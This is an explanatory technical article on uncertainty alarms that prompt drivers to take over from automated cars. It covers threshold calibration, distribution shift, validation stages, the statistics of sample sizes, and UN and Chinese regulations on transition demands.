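A car can alert the driver that it is becoming uncertain before it requests a takeover. *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) tested this kind of preparatory alert in an online simulation with 60 participants. With the alert, participants gave higher ratings for how much notice they had and how prepared they felt, and they better understood the reason for the takeover request. The alert made switching away from another activity only modestly easier, and highly distracted participants still found this difficult. An online simulation can't show how people would handle a real steering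 wheel, so the result supports an early alert but doesn't show how many seconds it gains.

A continuous display removes the need to choose a single moment to warn the driver. Wang and colleagues projected boxes around the objects the car had detected, and the path it planned to take, onto the view ahead. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation higher than those who saw both displays or neither display. Showing the planned path, with or without boxes, raised drivers' trust.

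Display type had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. A further analysis suggested that all three displays helped indirectly by improving awareness, but this is tentative because there were only 12 drivers per display. The rise in trust may not be a benefit, since the car failed in all six test events.

Wang and colleagues left out the numerical confidence score to avoid overloading drivers, so their results don't show how people would use a continuous uncertainty gauge. Neither do those of Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, who tested a separate alert. A gauge would probably help less than boxes, because if the network confidently overlooks a pedestrian, an attentive driver can notice the missing box, while the gauge stays low as if nothing were wrong. However, a network that maps images straight to steering produces no boxes, so the car would need a separate detector, which might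 make different mistakes from the controller. Neither display would help a Level 3 driver who is watching a film.

### When the car should stop by itself

If the time budget is negative, calling the driver is not enough. Suppose a car at 30 miles per hour raises an alarm three seconds, or 40 metres, before it would leave the road. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to respond begins braking with about 4 metres left, but an emergency stop takes 15 metres. If the car itself starts braking when the alarm sounds, it can stop within the 40 metres by braking fairly gently, at 2.2 metres per second squared.

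Stopping is also the better response in dense fog, or when the driver is asleep or doesn't react. Calling the driver is better when there is plenty of time and a human can resolve the difficulty, for example at roadworks. Calling the driver may also be safer on a busy motorway, where a car stopped in a lane is a hazard to those behind it.

At the first sign of trouble, the car can slow down and call the driver at the same time, then stop if the driver doesn't respond adequately. A driver who responds can cancel the stop before the car becomes an obstacle.

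Drivers will probably let the car act. *Do you trust me?* describes a test in which an experimenter in the back seat stood in for the automation. After a couple of hours on public roads, most participants did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. Drivers this passive might also fail to correct a needless or badly chosen manoeuvre.

A car that stops by itself must keep steering until it has stopped, but the network that normally steers is the one whose uncertainty triggered the warning. On a straight road, holding the wheel steady for a few seconds may be enough. On a bend, the car needs a second way to find its lane that still works in the conditions that made the network uncertain.

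## When a calibrated threshold stops working

A calibrated threshold has an expected false alarm rate, which depends on the scores in nominal driving, and an expected miss rate, which depends on the scores just before events. If all scores rise after calibration, false alarms increase and misses decrease. If all scores fall, the reverse happens. If only the scores before events fall, the miss rate rises while the false alarm rate stays the same.

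A distribution shift is a difference between the calibration data and the conditions of use. Drivers soon notice extra false alarms, but a higher miss rate can go unnoticed for much longer.

### New weather and new roads

Unfamiliar conditions usually raise the uncertainty score. This triggers more alarms, many of them on stretches the controller handles well, so the false alarm rate is often the first to exceed its calibrated limit. The miss rate can rise too, because new conditions cause new kinds of failure.

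Grewal and colleagues set their thresholds in simulated sunshine and then measured recall in bad weather and with damaged networks. These are the results three seconds before the failure:

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Damaged networks, sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 70% | 81% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 96% | 63% | 88% |
| SelfOracle | 89% | 62% | 41% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 62% | 91% |

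ThirdEye computes its score from attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most influence the steering. All four monitors did worse in moderate weather than in extreme weather, probably because mild rain or fog changes the image less, so the score rises later even though the car still ends up off the road. A monitor's performance in a snowstorm at night is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in drizzle.

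A learned driving controller can fail more often on unfamiliar road shapes than in an unfamiliar town. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced CARNOVEL, a set of simulated driving tasks with hills, roundabouts and unusual turns that the training town lacked. Two earlier controllers that had completed almost all their test routes in a second town succeeded in only 8% and 20% of trials at CARNOVEL's roundabouts. Calibration drives in the second town would not have revealed this weakness.

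Filos and colleagues built a controller that accounts for disagreement among an ensemble of networks. Each network rates possible paths by how likely an expert would be to drive them. In the most cautious version, the car chooses the path whose lowest rating is highest. This version performed better under the shift but still succeeded in only 42% of roundabout trials.

### A changed camera

A new camera model, a replacement windscreen or a slightly bent bracket changes every image the networks receive. The affected car's uncertainty scores jump on the date of the change, while those of other cars on the same roads do not. A lens that slowly clouds over shifts the scores gradually. The scores can move in either direction. A tilted view might make the networks disagree everywhere and trigger needless handovers, whereas blur might remove the details they would have disagreed about, so the car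 fails to hand over when it should.

*Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) cites simulator research in which driving got worse when the sensor set-up differed between training and testing. Training on several set-ups reduced the problem.

Replaying old recordings with simulated changes is a weak test of a new camera. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the live camera images of a Volkswagen Passat while a steering network similar to DAVE-2 drove it along a city street. Some alterations that had little effect when applied to recorded images caused unstable steering and driving failures on the road. The study measured driving, not uncertainty scores, but a threshold calibrated only on replayed images would also miss the feedback between steering and what the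 camera sees.

### A retrained controller

Retraining can change the scale of the score even if the car drives much as before. Suppose nominal window scores follow the Gamma curve from the earlier example, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of 2.51 then gives false alarms in 1% of windows. If retraining raises all scores by 20%, the rate rises to 3.3%. If it lowers them by 20%, the rate drops to 0.15%, but if the scores before events have also fallen by 20%, the alarm will miss some events that it used to catch.

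Retraining can also reduce recall without changing any scores, by removing the events that were easiest to detect. Suppose a controller has 100 events and the alarm catches 90. The company retrains the network on recordings of those 90, and 80 of them no longer occur. Of the 20 events left, the alarm misses the same 10 as before. Recall has fallen from 90% to 50%, although the car is safer.

The scores change across the whole fleet on the release date. Liang and colleagues warn that the size of their monitors' scores can't be compared between driving networks.

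Some controllers keep changing after their threshold is calibrated. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a method for adapting a driving model on the road without labels. Its training objective includes the entropy of the model's perception outputs. If adaptation lowers that entropy, an uncertainty score based on it would fall even if the driving had not improved. Filos and colleagues also tested a version of their controller that queries an expert when its uncertainty score exceeds a threshold, then learns from the answer, which changes the network that produces the scores.

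### A different mix of routes

A threshold can fail even if the car, the network and each type of road stay the same. Suppose an engineer calibrates on 9,000 dry windows and 1,000 wet ones, and sets the threshold for a false alarm rate of 1%, which allows 100 false alarms. If all 100 occur in wet windows, the rate is 10% in the wet and zero in the dry.

A driver in a rainy region who spends half the time on wet roads will have 5% of one-second windows flagged. On a day of constant rain, the rate will be 10%, or 360 flagged windows an hour instead of the planned 36. The calibration was correct for the mix of wet and dry driving in the calibration set, but the guarantee does not extend to wet drives alone, because they are not exchangeable with that set.

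A change in the mix of wet and dry driving can change the overall alarm rate even when the rate within each condition stays the same. Engineers can identify this cause from the log only if it records the conditions. If the rate within wet driving also changes, something other than the mix has changed.

The miss rate also depends on the mix of events, and it can change while the false alarm rate stays almost the same, so monitoring only false alarms can fail to reveal the change. When Liang and colleagues moved their frozen threshold for the UniAD network from the 220 new routes to 20 routes from another benchmark, the false alarm rate barely moved, from 5.5% to 5.6%, but the miss rate rose from 28% to 50%. Chance could explain some of that rise, because the researchers counted only the first event on each route, which left at most 20 events in the smaller set.

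### Separate thresholds for each condition

In the wet and dry example, the engineer could set a separate threshold for each condition, each with a false alarm rate of 1%. The wet threshold would be higher than the shared one and the dry threshold would be lower, so the alarm would catch more events on dry roads and fewer on wet roads. Because the driver may need the alarm most on wet roads, equal false alarm rates may not prevent the most accidents, although they are easy to explain.

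Separate thresholds also need more data. If the 1% limit applies to whole drives, the rank method described earlier needs at least 99 nominal drives for each threshold. If one drive in ten is wet, a team that records drives at random needs about 990 to get 99 wet ones. Separate thresholds for four kinds of weather, by day and by night, need at least 792 drives, with 99 in each of the eight combinations. Showing a miss rate below 5% in every combination would take at least 59 labelled failures in each, or 472 in total.

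The car must also recognise the condition. Suppose it mistakes a fifth of wet windows for dry ones and applies the lower threshold to them. At least 10% of those windows would cause false alarms, so the overall rate in the wet would be at least 2.8% instead of 1%. (This assumes that the car is no more likely to make the mistake in windows with low scores.)

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested a separate threshold for each weather condition on a related problem, detecting objects in camera images. Their network reports an object when its confidence exceeds the threshold, and they wanted it to miss no more than 20% of objects. It missed 25.1% in fog with a single threshold for all weather, but between 18.8% and 19.4% with separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand. The separate thresholds gave 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

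A threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. The camera-based weather estimators also could not reliably identify fog, the condition in which the single threshold had failed.

When Taylor and colleagues instead minimised a weighted total of misses and false detections, separate weather thresholds gave no benefit. The weighted total was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. Separate thresholds are therefore useful for keeping a promised error rate in every condition, but they may do little to reduce total harm. Whether this holds for handover alarms depends on how much the relation between score and danger varies with the weather.

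### Confident errors

New conditions can also make confident errors more common. In these errors, the controller is wrong but its uncertainty score stays low, so recalibrating the threshold can't help.

Filos and colleagues compared two scores on CARNOVEL, using 50 crashes by each of two controllers and the scores from four seconds before each crash. Their own controller was an ensemble, and the variance of the ratings across it was a useful warning. The other controller had a single network, and its score, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave its own plan, could not detect the crashes. Each controller crashed in its own scenes, so the scores were not compared on the same events.

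An ensemble helps only if its networks make different mistakes. In an illustration by Filos and colleagues, two of three networks prefer catastrophic paths, but the third rates those paths poorly, so the variance between the networks' ratings is high.

The recall reported for ensembles on damaged networks may be too high. Grewal and colleagues built their ensembles from retrained networks that could drive several laps without failing, and seem to have used them to score recordings of drives by the damaged networks. The ensembles' uncertainty could have risen because the view became unfamiliar as the car drifted towards the edge of the road. A damaged controller's own ensemble might share its flaw and show a smaller rise.

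Monitors trained on failures can also make confident errors. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) describes a failure detector for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. Yellow lines on a test runway caused the steering network to fail, but the detector predicted these failures poorly because its training data contained no runway with such lines.

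An engineer can check whether confident errors are becoming more common by tracking the share of reviewed events in which the uncertainty score stayed below the nominal median, and comparing that share before and after a software release or between cities.

### What a second monitor adds

A second monitor is useful if it catches failures that the first one misses. The average recall of each monitor gives only a range for how many extra failures the second one catches. Three seconds before failures in moderate weather, the 50-network ensemble had caught 70% of them and SelfOracle had caught 62%. Together they could have caught anywhere from 70%, if SelfOracle detected only failures that the ensemble also detected, to 100%. If their misses were independent, they would have caught 89%.

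For the damaged networks, ThirdEye caught 91% of failures three seconds ahead and the ensemble caught 81%, so adding ThirdEye to the ensemble would have caught at least another 10% of all failures. But ThirdEye also raised many more false alarms, with a precision of 41% against the ensemble's 94%. A fair test therefore compares the ensemble alone with the pair at the same total false alarm rate, because lowering the ensemble's threshold might have done just as well.

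A monitor may gain nothing from reading the driving network's internal features. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors that predicted when the path planned by VAD, a driving network, would be more than 2 metres off on average. A monitor that read the network's internal features had an area under the ROC curve of 0.868, compared with 0.924 for one that used only the car's state, the driving command and the planned path. Adding the internal features to the second monitor gave no statistically clear improvement.

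That comparison could favour the simpler monitor, because the error is computed from the planned path. Advani and colleagues therefore also predicted close approaches to other road users and contact with the road boundary, and got the same result. For LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes, the area was 0.825 with its outputs alone and 0.811 with internal features added.

Monitors that check the plan against the car's surroundings are more promising. Yu and colleagues mention hazard monitors that compare the planned path with the predicted movements of other road users, and safety rules that limit the car's motion. Such a check can reject a path that crosses another car's path even when the controller's uncertainty is low. But the check depends on the other car being detected, so it offers less protection if it uses the same camera and object detector as the controller. A radar that detects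 the other car independently would add information that the camera lacks.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Some systems keep the alarm rate steady by continually adjusting the threshold, raising it when too many alarms sound and lowering it when too few do. This can compensate for harmless changes, such as a new season or an ageing camera, without any labels.

The same adjustment can hide a slow fault. Suppose a camera bracket works loose and raises all nominal scores by 1% a week. The software resets the threshold each week so that 1% of the previous week's windows would have exceeded it. With the Gamma curve used above, about 1.1% of windows cause an alarm each week. After a year, scores are 68% higher than at the start. The original threshold would now flag about 15% of windows, but the adjusted one still flags 1.1%.

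Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, proves mathematically that a monitor that adapts to harmless drift also adapts to faults that develop in the same way. A steady alarm rate shows that the adjustment is working, but the monitor may no longer be able to detect danger.

One safeguard is to keep the original threshold running alongside the adjusted one, without letting it trigger handovers, and record the gap between the two. The team can inspect the car when the gap reaches a set limit. They have to check both the driving and the camera, because they can't tell from the scores alone whether the drift is harmless.

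### Rules for recalibration

*Confidence‐driven weighted retraining for predicting safety‐critical failures in autonomous driving systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) lists four problems in updating a monitor: choosing the new data, deciding when to update, switching monitors without interrupting the service, and checking that the new monitor still meets its requirements. These problems lead to the following rules for a handover threshold.

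- Recalibrate after every planned change. This includes a new controller version, a new way of computing the score, a different camera or camera position, and a new region or road type. There is no need to wait for the data to reveal an update the company installed itself. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), a set of drift detectors took about 10 minutes to agree that something had changed after a software update.
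- Set a trigger for unplanned changes. If the limit is one nominal drive in 100 with a false alarm, four or more in a sample of 100 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. A monthly check on new drives would then cause a needless investigation about once every four and a half years. Unusually low scores should also trigger a review, as should any serious event without an alarm.
- Find the cause before moving the threshold. Compare scores by condition, car, camera and software version. A higher threshold would silence the extra alarms from a loose camera, but the camera would still be loose.
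- Collect data that match the next period of use. Record nominal drives with the current controller and camera, in the expected mix of conditions, and keep older conditions that will return, such as winter roads. Events need to come from the current controller too.
- Check drives independently before calling them normal. Stocco and Tonella retrain SelfOracle on images that caused alarms although the car was driving well. In a simulator, this greatly reduced false alarms and preserved early failure prediction. They judge driving quality by the distance from the lane centre or by dropout uncertainty. The second measure is risky for this purpose, because confident errors would enter the new data as normal driving.
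- Test the new threshold on old and new conditions separately. In the connected-vehicle study, retraining on 60% new and 40% old data gave an F1 score of 0.65 on data from after the update and 0.69 on data from before it. A single average could have hidden a loss on either.

A new controller version should start without an approved threshold. The old value may be on the wrong scale, and even if it isn't, the old recall was measured on failures that retraining may have removed. The new version can compute its scores during supervised drives without triggering handovers while the team collects nominal data and labelled failures. Until the new threshold passes its tests, customers' cars can keep the old controller and its threshold. If the company later withdraws the new controller and returns to the old one, it has to restore the old threshold too.

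## Validating the threshold before use in a vehicle

Before a new threshold can trigger handovers, the team tests it in stages, starting where mistakes do no harm and ending with customers on public roads. They write down the pass marks in advance and freeze the network, the scoring method, the threshold and any persistence rule for the whole sequence. If they change any of these, they start again with fresh test drives.

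| Stage | Question | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched test drives | Do the error rates from calibration hold on new recordings? | The 95% bound on either error rate is above its limit |
| Closed-loop simulation, alarm off and on | Does acting on the alarm prevent more harm than it causes? | The alarm prevents too few crashes, or causes new ones that nobody can explain |
| Silent running in real cars | How often would the alarm sound on real roads? | False alarms exceed the hourly limit, or scores differ from those in testing |
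| Closed-track tests with drivers | Do ordinary drivers take over in time and drive safely? | More drivers fail than the plan allows |
| Supervised road tests | Does the complete system work in traffic? | A serious event occurs without an alarm |
| Monitoring after release | Do the rates hold over far more driving? | A recalibration trigger fires |

Silent running requires nothing from the driver, so it can begin while simulations are still under way. Nobody should have to rely on the alarm until it has passed the first three stages.

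### Untouched test drives

The team runs the alarm once over the test drives and compares the unfavourable end of each confidence interval with the limit. An alarm that misses 2 of 60 independent events has an observed miss rate of 3.3%, but it fails a 5% limit because the 95% upper bound is about 10%.

If the alarm fails and the team adjusts the threshold, it has to record new drives for the next test, because repeated attempts on the same drives make it more likely that a bad alarm will pass. If a bad alarm has a 5% chance of passing each time, the chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts is about 40%. Variants of one alarm tested on the same drives aren't independent, so the real chance is lower, but it still grows with every attempt. The team can add the old test drives to the calibration set.

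### Simulation with the alarm off and on

In closed-loop simulation, the team runs each scenario twice with the same starting point and traffic settings, once with the alarm disconnected and once with it active. Suppose the car crashes in 40 of 200 scenarios without the alarm and in 12 with it. This is a net reduction of 28 crashes, but comparing the runs pair by pair might show that the alarm prevented 32 and caused 4, perhaps by handing over control in the middle of a bend that the controller was about to complete.

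The simulation should draw each driver's reaction time from a realistic range and include some drivers who never respond. If every driver reacts in the average time, the test leaves out the slow ones.

In 2019, Michelmore and colleagues compared runs with and without an alarm. They placed a car 40 metres from a stationary vehicle on a road in the CARLA simulator, in fixed weather. The network steered from greyscale images of only 64 by 48 pixels. They built three versions, each with a different way of sampling plausible networks. The first used Monte Carlo dropout. The second used variational inference, which learned a normal distribution for each weight in only the last four layers and drew networks from those distributions. The third used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that collects sample networks roughly in proportion to how plausible they are.

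The researchers let the networks drive without an alarm and watched how the uncertainty changed as the car approached the obstacle. They then set the car to slow when decision confidence fell below 0.7 or mutual information exceeded 0.45, and to brake and call the operator when confidence fell below 0.6.

With the variational network, the probability of a safe run in unfamiliar conditions rose from 0.00 ± 0.05 to 0.90 ± 0.05. On the familiar road, it was 1.00 ± 0.05, and the car never prompted the operator to take over. The familiar-road result is needed to interpret the first, because a car that stopped immediately in every situation would also avoid the obstacle.

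The margins come from the sampling bound described earlier, which would require 738 runs for each figure at 95% confidence. Michelmore and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor the confidence level. Even 738 runs would cover only 37 minutes of ordinary driving if each lasted three seconds, about the time it takes to travel 40 metres at 30 miles per hour. A system with no needless handovers in that time could still have a true rate of almost five an hour.

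The researchers chose the limits after watching runs of the same set-up, so the 0.90 may not hold for other obstacles. Hundreds of runs towards one parked vehicle can precisely measure how the alarm responds to that vehicle, but they provide only one example of how it responds to obstacles in general.

The car braked itself, so the study did not test a human takeover. At 30 miles per hour, automatic braking could still work if the uncertainty rose 20 metres from the obstacle, but a driver with an average takeover time would brake too late even if the alarm sounded at the full 40 metres.

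### The same controllers on a roundabout

A separate experiment measured how safely the three versions drove without the stopping system. Michelmore and colleagues trained the car on drives in which CARLA's autopilot took the first exit at a roundabout, and started it about 10 metres from the roundabout. They counted a run as safe if the car stayed within set boundaries. They then varied the weather.

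In the training weather, only the dropout version had a perfect score. Its safety probability was 0.87 across other weather without rain, and 0.58 when rain was included. That drop would occur if a third of the runs were in rain and the car failed in all of them. Across all weather, the variational version scored 0.91 and the Hamiltonian version 0.77.

Testing only in clear weather would therefore have favoured the version that did worst overall. Michelmore and colleagues expect that retraining the dropout version in all weather would restore its perfect score, but the retrained network would need a new threshold.

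The Hamiltonian version's predictions varied most. The researchers consider this variation useful for avoiding collisions, but that version also drove the car outside the boundaries more often. A reviewer therefore needs to know both how safely the controller drives and how well its uncertainty predicts trouble.

### How many events are enough

The earlier calculation, in which 59 failures caught without a miss supported a miss rate below 5%, has a simple general form. If an alarm catches all n independent events, and the team accepts a 5% chance of being wrong, then

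95% upper bound on the miss rate ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% requires the alarm to catch about 300 events without a miss. The exact numbers are below, along with the amount of driving needed if the controller has one event per 1,000 hours.

| Misses in the test | Events needed | Hours of driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 299,000 |
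| 1 | 473 | 473,000 |
| 2 | 628 | 628,000 |

A hundred test cars, each driving eight hours a day, would take just over a year to reach 300,000 hours. Any change to the network during that year would restart the count.

A good alarm can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of catching 300 events in a row. For an 80% chance of passing, the true miss rate has to be about 0.07%. Allowing one or two misses makes a good alarm more likely to pass, but the test takes longer.

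Establishing the false alarm rate takes much less driving. Thirty hours without a false alarm, or about 105 hours with five, are enough to show that the rate is below 0.1 an hour. The drives have to cover the conditions of use, and more hours are needed if false alarms come in clusters. A team can therefore confirm the false alarm rate on real roads within weeks, but most of the evidence on misses has to come from failures that the team creates.

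### Simulated and injected failures

Engineers can create failures by adding obstacles and bad weather in a simulator, or by altering the images a real camera sends to the network. Three hundred such failures are a useful sample only if they resemble the failures customers will encounter.

The first thing to compare is the mix of failures in the simulator and on the road. Suppose the alarm catches 98% of failures in strange-looking scenes and 60% of failures in familiar-looking ones. If 80% of the simulated failures are in strange scenes, recall in the simulator will be 90%. If only 20% of failures on the road are in strange scenes, recall on the road will be 68%, even if the simulator reproduces every scene perfectly. Records of real takeovers and crashes can help estimate the proportions on the road.

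The uncertainty score also has to respond to a simulated failure as it would to a real one. Rendered rain may look artificial enough to raise the score by itself, which would make the alarm seem better at detecting failures than it is. A team can check this by comparing scores in rendered rain with scores in real rain of similar intensity.

The strongest check is to reconstruct real failures in the simulator and compare the simulated uncertainty scores with those from the road, second by second. If the score crosses the threshold four seconds before the failure in the simulator but only two seconds before it on the road, recall is the same in both, but a driver who needs three seconds to take over would be too late on the road.

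Testers should also compare injected failures with the controller's natural ones. Cutting off the camera image is easy to do and to detect. The alarm is more likely to miss cases where the network confidently follows the wrong lane marking, which are also harder to produce on demand. A test set that leaves out such confident errors will overstate the alarm's recall.

### Silent running on real roads

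In silent running, the controller drives under human supervision while the system records every alarm it would have raised. The driver hears nothing.

The team first has to check that the car computes the same uncertainty score as the laboratory version. Replaying the car's recorded images through the laboratory version should give nearly identical values. Image compression or lower-precision arithmetic on the car's processor may cause differences, and a threshold near the top of the nominal range is sensitive even to small ones.

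Keeping the alarm silent also makes it easier to judge, because the controller often carries on and reviewers can see whether it coped.

Missed events are harder to find because no alarm marks them. With one event per 1,000 hours, a random sample of 50 hours has a 5% chance of containing any. Reviewers will find more by looking at every takeover, hard braking manoeuvre and lane departure, whatever the uncertainty score was at the time.

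### Drivers on a closed track

For closed-track tests, engineers make the alarm audible, and people who don't work for the manufacturer have to respond to it. The car drives towards a soft target or a blocked lane, the engineers inject a failure, and a second set of brakes protects the participant. A takeover is successful only if it ends without a collision, a lane departure, or braking hard enough to endanger a car behind.

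Practice shortens takeover times, so only each participant's first, unexpected alarm should count towards the main result. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many people are tested, and giving each person more alarms would not make up for testing too few. If 59 out of 59 participants take over successfully, the failure rate for similar drivers is below 5% at 95% confidence.

The track test has to give drivers as much time to take over as the alarm gave in earlier tests. Drivers who succeed with eight seconds may fail with the four that the alarm usually gives. If the times match, the share of events the alarm catches can be multiplied by the share of those that drivers handle. If both are 95%, about 90% of events end safely.

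### Supervised road tests and release

On public roads, a trained safety driver hears the alarms but must intervene whenever necessary, without waiting for one. The team records each intervention that no alarm prompted as a possible missed alarm. Road tests can reveal problems that track tests can't, such as three alarms in a row at the same junction, or traffic behind that reacts badly when the car slows.

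A 1,000-hour test provides little evidence about the miss rate if events occur on average once per 1,000 hours, because it has a 37% chance of containing none. A clean result should therefore not replace the evidence from simulated failures.

Customers' cars can supply the missing hours of driving. If 10,000 cars each drive an hour a day, they cover 300,000 hours in 30 days and encounter about 300 events. With a miss rate of 1%, the system would raise no alarm for about three of them. Starting with 500 cars would expose fewer customers to missed alarms, but the same amount of driving would take 600 days. A staged release is a compromise, and it requires a way to switch the feature off remotely if the results are poor.

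If a car saves data only after alarms, developers can measure its false alarms after release but not its misses. Hard braking, a sudden takeover or a collision should therefore trigger a recording even when no alarm has sounded. The recording should include the preceding uncertainty scores, the threshold and the software version.

### What the rules require

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to Level 3 lane-keeping systems that drive at up to 130 kilometres per hour. They may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as bad weather or missing lane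 markings, it must come as soon as the system detects the event. The sequence is then:

1. The car gives a visual signal together with sound or vibration, and keeps driving. It may slow down, but normally it may not stop.
2. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and includes vibration if the car is moving.
3. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins to stop by itself, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

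The car may begin this stop immediately after a severe failure, and it must brake hard or swerve if a collision is imminent. An unfamiliar scene would probably not count as a severe failure, which the regulation compares to the breakdown of an electronic control unit. An uncertain network may therefore have to keep driving for at least ten seconds after the alarm. At 130 kilometres per hour, the car covers 361 metres in that time and another 163 while stopping. An alarm three seconds before the car leaves the road is far too late to allow for both the wait and the stop.

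The regulation requires the system to recognise "all situations" in which it must return control. Taken literally, this allows no misses, but no finite test can prove a miss rate of zero. The requirements for transition demands and the safety assessment do not specify an uncertainty threshold or a permitted rate of false or missed demands.

Manufacturers must declare which types of situation trigger a demand for the human to take control. They must also set a validation target and show that the system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Suitable evidence includes road tests and tests with real end users. The approval authority inspects the plans and results and makes spot checks. The United Nations text requires manufacturers to report changes to the sensors or their mounting, which may need further assessment.

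A manufacturer can derive a limit on misses from this comparison with manual driving:

Share of events that may go wrong = manual crash rate / (event rate × chance that an unhandled event ends in a crash)

Suppose, using invented figures, that manual driving leads to one serious crash per 500,000 hours, the controller has one event per 1,000 hours, and one in ten unhandled events would end in such a crash. To match manual driving, at most 2% of events may go unhandled. If drivers respond successfully to 99% of timely alarms, the alarm must sound in time for about 99% of events. The real limit would have to be stricter, because this calculation leaves no allowance for crashes outside these events, including any caused by needless handovers.

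GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports in *ADS* (2026) that the UN's vehicle forum established a broader set of rules on 24 June 2026, with three abstentions. This global technical regulation on automated driving systems covers systems that perform the whole driving task, so it does not apply to alarms in Level 2 cars. It does not bind drivers or manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each participating country is expected to start its own process for adopting the regulation, and can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

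The UN forum also approved a parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that use type approval. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July 2026. It will be adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it isn't yet in force.

The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both rely on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but that the rules do not prescribe fixed test procedures. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, likewise describes an approach without a single performance metric. Under such rules, the manufacturer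 chooses the uncertainty threshold and must justify it.

The required evidence resembles the stages above. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a shared method for validating vehicles, and GlobalAutoRegs lists virtual, track and real-world testing, followed by monitoring after release. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a June amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For an uncertainty alarm, this documentation should show that the score behaves similarly in the simulator and on the road, because a simulator can reproduce the car's motion accurately and still give misleading scores.

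China's GB 44721-2026 will be mandatory for Level 3 and Level 4 systems from 1 July 2027. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) says the standard covers the driving task, interaction with users, safety assurance and remote assistance. China's representative told the UN working group that the national rules build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions. A manufacturer should therefore check the Chinese text for specific limits on takeover requests rather than assume a safety case written for the UN rules will be enough.

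Two voluntary standards, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, provide a process for choosing and defending limits, but neither prescribes a universal uncertainty threshold or miss rate for handover alarms. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading a scene. Developers who follow it set acceptance criteria and validation targets and justify them. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including their training data.

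### Evidence a reviewer should ask for

- The exact versions of the network and score calculation, the threshold, and the rules for pooling and persistence, with the date on which the team froze them.
- The event definition, the limits on false alarms and misses, and the calculation that links those limits to overall crash risk.
- The number of independent events, misses, false alarms and driving hours in the untouched test drives. Percentages alone hide small samples. The supplier should also state how many earlier versions it tried on the same drives.
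- A list of all missed events with their scores, showing which ones a lower threshold would have caught and which were confident errors.
- Paired simulation results with the alarm off and on, including every crash that occurred only with the alarm on.
- Evidence that simulated failures are realistic, with scores from real failures next to scores from their reconstructions, and the proportions of each type in the test and on the road.
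- False alarms per hour from silent running, separated by weather and type of road, along with the worst single drive.
- The full range of lead times and takeover times, including drivers who never responded. The drivers should resemble customers and should not have practised.
- A description of what the car does if nobody responds, how long it has to keep driving, and whether it still depends on the network that raised the alarm.
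- A list of conditions that the tests left out, and of how the car is prevented from using the feature in them.
- A monitoring plan that states what the car records when no alarm sounds, which results trigger a review, and who can switch the feature off.
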